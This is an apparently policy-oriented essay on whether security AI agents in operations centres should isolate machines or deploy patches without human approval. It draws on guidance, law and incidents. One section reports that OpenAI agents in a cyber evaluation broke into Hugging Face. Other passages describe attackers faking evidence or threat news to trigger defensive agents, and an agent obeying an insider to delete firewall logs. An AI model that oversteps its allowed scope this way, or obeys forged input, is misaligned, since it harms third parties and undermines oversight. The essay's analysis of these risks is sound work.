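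About three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat overblown. TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* credits a standard protection, which randomizes where programs sit in memory, with making the attack much harder in practice than in a demonstration. Some of the shutdowns may have prevented break-ins, and more break-ins may still come to light. But an agent with authority to disconnect every exposed site would have caused a much larger outage than people did, in response to a threat that mostly didn't materialize.

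One defender's speed also hurt others. The security company Chainguard, which had received the fix early, released repaired software packages before the official date. Anyone could then compare the old and new versions to find the flaws, while most users still had no update. An agent that publishes each fix as soon as it passes its tests would create the same problem every time. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for future cases, which leaves maintainers to decide who learns about a flaw first.

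Even after installing the fix, many teams struggled to confirm that it had worked. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that version numbers were unreliable and that external scans could wrongly show a server as either vulnerable or safe. An agent that checked its work with such a scan could have reported a vulnerable server as safe. The Japanese response centre JPCERT/CC advised users to update promptly but to test thoroughly first.

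### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which were taking part in a cyber evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Those numbers are the best support for the claim that people can't keep up. If each of the 700 agents had caused one containment request, an analyst who spent 10 minutes on each would have needed almost 117 hours, or nearly five days without sleep, while the attack lasted three days. Security software groups related alerts into one incident, so the real queue would have been shorter, but an attacker with hundreds of agents could try to make its activity look unrelated.

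Approval also can't explain OpenAI's delay in containing its agents, because removing an approval step saves no time until someone has recognized what to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

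These dates don't show how much of Hugging Face's own response ran automatically, whether automatic containment would have stopped the agents sooner, or whether it failed.

Afterwards OpenAI began using the term "Defender's Window" for a limited period in which defenders can use the strongest models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar ones. This is an argument for acting quickly over a period of months. It supports giving defenders good models early and paying for repairs, and is compatible with a person approving every patch.

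### Errors at the speed of software

An agent that acts in seconds can repeat one mistake across thousands of machines before anybody notices. A person who approves each isolation by hand can also make mistakes, but not as quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 crashed an average of about 109,000 computers a minute until the company withdrew it.

Supporters of automatic action can respond by proposing a cap. For example, software could isolate up to 10 machines an hour on its own and need approval for any more. This limits the damage from a bad rule without delaying the first, most urgent actions. However, an intruder could use up the cap with decoys, so that the response to the real attack has to wait for an analyst. Separate caps for laptops, servers and accounts would make that harder.

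### Answers that change from one run to the next

The analyst firm Forrester has long been sceptical of autonomous SOCs. In 2022 its analyst Allie Mellen called the idea a pipe dream, according to Vectra AI. By August 2026 she was advising buyers to examine accuracy, repeatability, explainability and how vendors test their systems. "It's difficult to trust a technology that won't always answer in the same way," she said.

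Her later objection is stronger because better models don't automatically remove it. A language model may reach different verdicts on the same alert. A manager who approves a class of actions in advance relies on the agent's past record, and that record is less predictive if the agent might decide the same case differently tomorrow. This inconsistency also makes mistakes harder to investigate, since a rerun may not reproduce them.

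People aren't perfectly consistent either. The engineers who labelled Amazon's benchmark disagreed on about 8% of the cases. A repeatable answer can also be wrong, since a badly written playbook produces the same mistake every time.

A SOC can also use the variation as a safeguard by running the agent three times and acting only if all three verdicts agree. If the agent wrongly calls a certain harmless alert malicious in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, all three will be wrong only once in 1,000 times. The agent would also act on fewer real attacks, because one that recognizes an attack in 90% of runs does so three times in a row only 73% of the time. The remaining cases would go to an analyst. The runs are unlikely to be fully independent, since each sees the same misleading evidence, so the real gain would be smaller. Mellen's concern therefore supports measuring repeatability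 for each action before removing its approval gate more than it supports keeping every gate.

### Most of the speed without dropping approval

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, mainly because people can approve some actions in advance. In the busy SOC, approving three of every five requests beforehand cut late answers from 62% to 6% of all actions. The organization gets most of the speed, and a person still decides on the rest. The natural candidates for advance approval are actions that affect one user and that staff can easily undo, such as isolating a laptop or containing an account for a few hours.

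A good argument for removing all human approval gates is that attackers mainly want servers and administrator accounts, which is where a cautious organization keeps its gates. A policy that protects laptops in seconds but takes an hour to protect the sign-in server defends the less valuable target better.

One option is a weaker automatic response on important systems, like the one Microsoft's attack disruption already uses on domain controllers. A small, temporary restriction gives the analyst time to decide about a larger one. Whether it gives enough time depends on how the attacker adapts, which only a record of real incidents could show. Vendors could also publish the times of each alert, approval request, approval and action, which would show how much of the response time was spent waiting for a person.

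### Responses that attackers provoke

The SANS Institute's warning about disabled accounts also applies to other automatic responses, since an attacker may be able to fake the activity that triggers them. Advance approval doesn't help much, because the forged evidence matches the kind of case a person approved.

PHP2Shell suggests that false information could mislead a defensive agent as well as false activity could. Before the official notice, a wrong release time and a wrong severity score of 10.0 spread on social media. The true score was 9.2, so the threat was still serious. But an agent that reads threat news and is allowed to take sites offline would have acted on whatever was circulating, and next time somebody could invent the entire threat.

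People fall for forged evidence too, and a hurried analyst with 20 requests waiting may be no harder to fool than software. But a person can phone the administrator whose account seems to be attacking the network. An agent with permission to contact staff could make some of these checks too, provided it uses a channel the attacker doesn't control.

The more practical defence is to require independent evidence before a disruptive action. It is harder to fake both a file that matches known malware and an unusual sign-in from the same machine than to fake either alone. News of a flaw should count as evidence only when it comes from the software's maintainers or a national agency. If an attacker could supply all the evidence and the action would stop other people's work, it should still need a person's approval, even if that takes longer than 29 minutes.

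## Who is responsible when no one approved the action

At the end of 2026, few rules stop an organization from letting a security agent act without approval. Government guidance advises against it for serious actions. The main US catalogue of security controls requires approval for changes but lets each organization decide which changes need it, and the EU's AI Act barely applies to security tools. When an unapproved action goes wrong, responsibility depends mostly on who turned the feature on and what the vendor contract says.

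### What the security agencies advise

The strictest advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, non-binding guidance that ASD published on May 1, 2026 with five other agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. It recommends that organizations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out much containment.

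ASD and its partners want an agent to get credentials for a high-impact action only when it needs them. They also want software to check the agent's authority at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that was checked only at start-up.

Under the guidance, the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If an agent's own verdict of "confirmed ransomware" is enough to allow isolation, the system comes close to breaking that rule. Agreement between several agents is enough for moderate-stakes actions, but high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. Organizations should also rate each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and be able to reverse what an agent has done.

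The guidance makes no exemption for defensive agents. In one of its cautionary examples, a company gives a patching agent broad access to its devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

The guidance also recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. That is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but when a containment agent stops, the attacker stays connected. The guidance ends by putting resilience and reversibility ahead of "efficiency gains", a phrase that understates the importance of minutes lost during an intrusion.

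The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), written for defenders, is more permissive. It expects AI to run several response playbooks at once during a surge of incidents, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. It requires a person's approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" but also allows autonomous actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible, and these two rules are hard to combine.

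Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the first rule seems to require approval, but the action also fits the second rule. The two rules are consistent if approval given in advance counts, which is probably the intention. But an auditor who reads the first rule literally could object to every automatic isolation.

In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ASD called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It still advised organizations to increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

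Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim guidance on agents in August. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the guidance asks organizations to choose an agent's autonomy first and to strengthen the other controls as autonomy rises. Heaton describes agents that only suggest, agents that act with approval for each step and agents that act alone, then lists the terms in, on and out of the loop. If the terms match the descriptions in order, "on the loop" means approving each step, which contradicts the usual meaning. The mistake may be Heaton's, but a firm that copied it into a policy would expect an approval step where none exists.

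The NCSC came closer to a rule for defensive agents in September, when it published *One does not simply defend agentically* by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. The post argues that defenders' problems are mostly political, while attackers' are mostly technical. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon wants defenders to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the least risky first, which often means the agent only advises. He warns that autonomous defence might otherwise struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks.

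Chismon also wants research on how to prove that a "low-risk" action is low-risk. For example, AI might analyze traffic logs to show that an organization knows every way clients connect. This matters for containment because isolating a server is low-risk only if nobody depends on it, and many organizations don't have a complete list of who does.

On November 30, the US agency CISA warned that intruders were using language-model attack tools against federal agencies and critical infrastructure. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA urged "advance authorization". MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* describes this more specifically as designating personnel who may contain an attack. Staff would then not have to find a manager at night before acting, but a person would still be involved in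 the decision.

That may still be too slow. MeriTalk also quotes an executive at Elastic, a security software vendor, who says attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. An authorized person who needs 10 minutes to check a request would usually finish too late, even with no other work.

Australia's rules for its own agencies are looser than ASD's advice. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard allows either a human in the loop or a human on the loop, as long as a named person is accountable for outcomes and records let others trace them. An agency could therefore let an AI agent isolate servers while a person watches and still meet the standard, even though this would go against ASD's advice.

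### Change control in American federal systems

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, is mandatory for US federal agencies, and many other organizations adopt it voluntarily. For systems of moderate or high impact, control CM-3 requires organizations to decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it with its security effects in mind, and keep a record.

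Under CM-3, an agency could approve a class of isolations in advance or decide that a temporary isolation isn't a controlled change. The catalogue also includes an optional control for software that automatically disables a system when it detects certain violations. Patching is more restricted, because a separate control requires flaw repairs to go through the same change process and be tested before installation. An agent that wrote and deployed its own patch would need both steps.

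None of this was written with language-model agents in mind, and NIST is preparing overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of controls and guidance, tailored from a standard baseline to a particular use. One planned overlay covers organizations that use single agents or groups of agents.

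It is the last of five documents in the release order NIST (2026) set out in January. NIST expected to publish drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027. Federal agencies that deploy security agents at the end of 2026 therefore have to interpret the general catalogue themselves.

### Two European laws

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand such a system, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require approval before each action, except in some biometric identification, where two people have to confirm a match. A human on the loop could therefore satisfy the oversight requirement.

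Most security agents fall outside this duty. High-risk systems include safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, but under a recital, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A recital guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself. An agent that also scored employees' behaviour for their managers could still be high-risk under the Act's employment category. Even then, the duty wouldn't apply until December 2027, because the EU has postponed it.

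The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, encourages updates without prior approval. From December 2027, manufacturers must be able to fix flaws through security updates and, where applicable, install these automatically by default. Users must have an easy way to opt out and to postpone an update.

The two laws can conflict when one product falls under both. Suppose a small company uses AI software to screen job applicants. The AI Act treats this as a high-risk use and requires someone at the company to understand how the software behaves. But a security update that replaces a vulnerable model could install itself overnight and change which applicants the software favors, leaving that person to supervise a system they no longer understand. The manufacturer could avoid much of this problem by separating security repairs from other changes, as the Cyber Resilience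 Act requires where technically feasible, but not when the flaw is in the model itself.

The conflict is milder for hospitals and power plants. Under another recital, the automatic-update requirement doesn't apply where users wouldn't reasonably expect such updates, including in professional networks and especially in critical environments where an update could interfere with operations. The organizations that a bad update would harm most can therefore keep requiring human approval before installing one.

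The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The law doesn't require anyone to approve the fix, but its deadlines push manufacturers to judge quickly whether a flaw is being exploited. It is less clear when these deadlines start if a manufacturer's agent recognizes an exploited flaw at night and nobody reads its finding until morning. The company could argue that it became aware only in the morning, though a regulator might disagree if the company had let the same agent act on its findings.

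### What vendors say they answer for

GitHub says it is accountable for the quality of its suggested patches, while customers are responsible for deciding which ones to merge. Marcelo Oliveira gave this answer when Help Net Security asked whose incident it is if an AI patch closes one flaw and opens another, but he didn't say what consequences GitHub would face. The division is still reasonable because Agentic Autofix stops at a draft pull request, which gives the customer a real chance to reject the patch.

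Containment often happens without anyone at the customer approving the specific action. The customer's decision may be a setting that someone chose a year earlier, or a default that nobody there chose. The administrator who asked on Microsoft's forum about a disabled account apparently did not know about attack disruption, which is on by default, until it acted. If the vendor made the decision for the customer and required a support case to undo it, saying that the customer decided is a weak defence.

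Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, saying that it had turned off automatic updates and never permitted the file that crashed its computers. Delta put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta's claims of gross negligence and computer trespass proceed, so a cap may not settle the dispute when the customer says it never gave permission. CrowdStrike's public terms at the time also said that its software was not for use in direct or indirect life-support systems.

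A managed service adds another party, an outside company that watches a client's alerts and responds to them. The company can isolate the client's machines at night because the client has authorized this in the contract, which serves as the approval. The contract should therefore say which actions the company may take, which machines are exempt, whom it has to phone first and who restores service after a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors who is accountable when the AI makes an error and how they find, investigate and correct errors, and a client that asks before signing can still negotiate these points.

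### A hospital server isolated overnight

Suppose a hospital has three security analysts and none on shift at night. Four months ago, its IT director turned on a playbook that isolates any machine when a triage agent flags malicious activity on it with high confidence. At 2:40 one morning, a software supplier's engineer logs in remotely to repair the server that holds patients' drug charts. The agent misclassifies the login as an intrusion, and the playbook isolates the server. Nurses work from paper until an analyst reconnects it at 7:15.

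| Rule or contract | Did the isolation need approval that night? | Who answers for the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Yes, as a high-impact action | Whoever the hospital named beforehand |
| ASD's guidance for defenders | Almost certainly, since an isolation with these effects is hardly "narrow" | The human defender |
| SP 800-53, if it is a federal veterans' hospital | Only if the hospital controls this type of change and hadn't approved it in advance | The hospital |
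| AI Act | No | Not covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | The vendor for flaws in its product, but probably not for a wrong verdict |
| GitHub's principle, applied to containment | The customer decides | The vendor for the verdict's quality, the hospital for acting on it |
| Terms like CrowdStrike's in 2024 | The customer decides | The vendor up to a cap, with a dispute over whether drug charts are "indirect" life support |

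The Cyber Resilience Act could matter more if an attacker had caused the isolation. If the attacker had done so through a flaw like the Kibana flaw CVE-2026-72665, the manufacturer would have to report the exploitation.

ASD makes the human defender accountable, but no defender was there. Responsibility falls most naturally on the IT director, who approved isolation for every machine without exempting those that patients depend on. In the EU, the hospital's management would also share responsibility. The NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for essential services, requires managers to approve and oversee the organization's security measures, and member states must be able to hold them liable for breaches of those duties.

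Following *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a practitioner's checklist, would have caught the mistake earlier. It recommends requiring approval for any action with a wide blast radius "however sure the AI sounds", and naming who approves, who covers for them and who can undo a wrong action. It also recommends that permission to act alone expire unless the accountable person renews it. It suggests reviewing an agent's autonomy level when, for example, people have to undo two of its actions in a quarter. That threshold is sensible for an agent that acts on laptops, but for one that acts on a drug-chart server the review would come too late.

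Suppose the playbook had required approval and the engineer had been a real intruder. Nobody answers the request, and by 7:15 the intruder has encrypted the drug charts and the backups. Patients are much worse off, yet the approval gate was correct under most of the guidance. An IT director who worries about blame therefore has a reason to keep the gate even when removing it would do less harm on average. Agencies could correct this by asking organizations to justify requiring approval for urgent actions as carefully as they justify removing that requirement, including who will answer requests at night.

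The hospital could reduce the risk in both cases without hiring a night shift. The playbook could block the suspicious account but leave the server running, and one person could be on call with authority to reconnect machines. If that person needs half an hour to check with the supplier by phone, the engineer loses half an hour of work, but the nurses can still use the drug charts.
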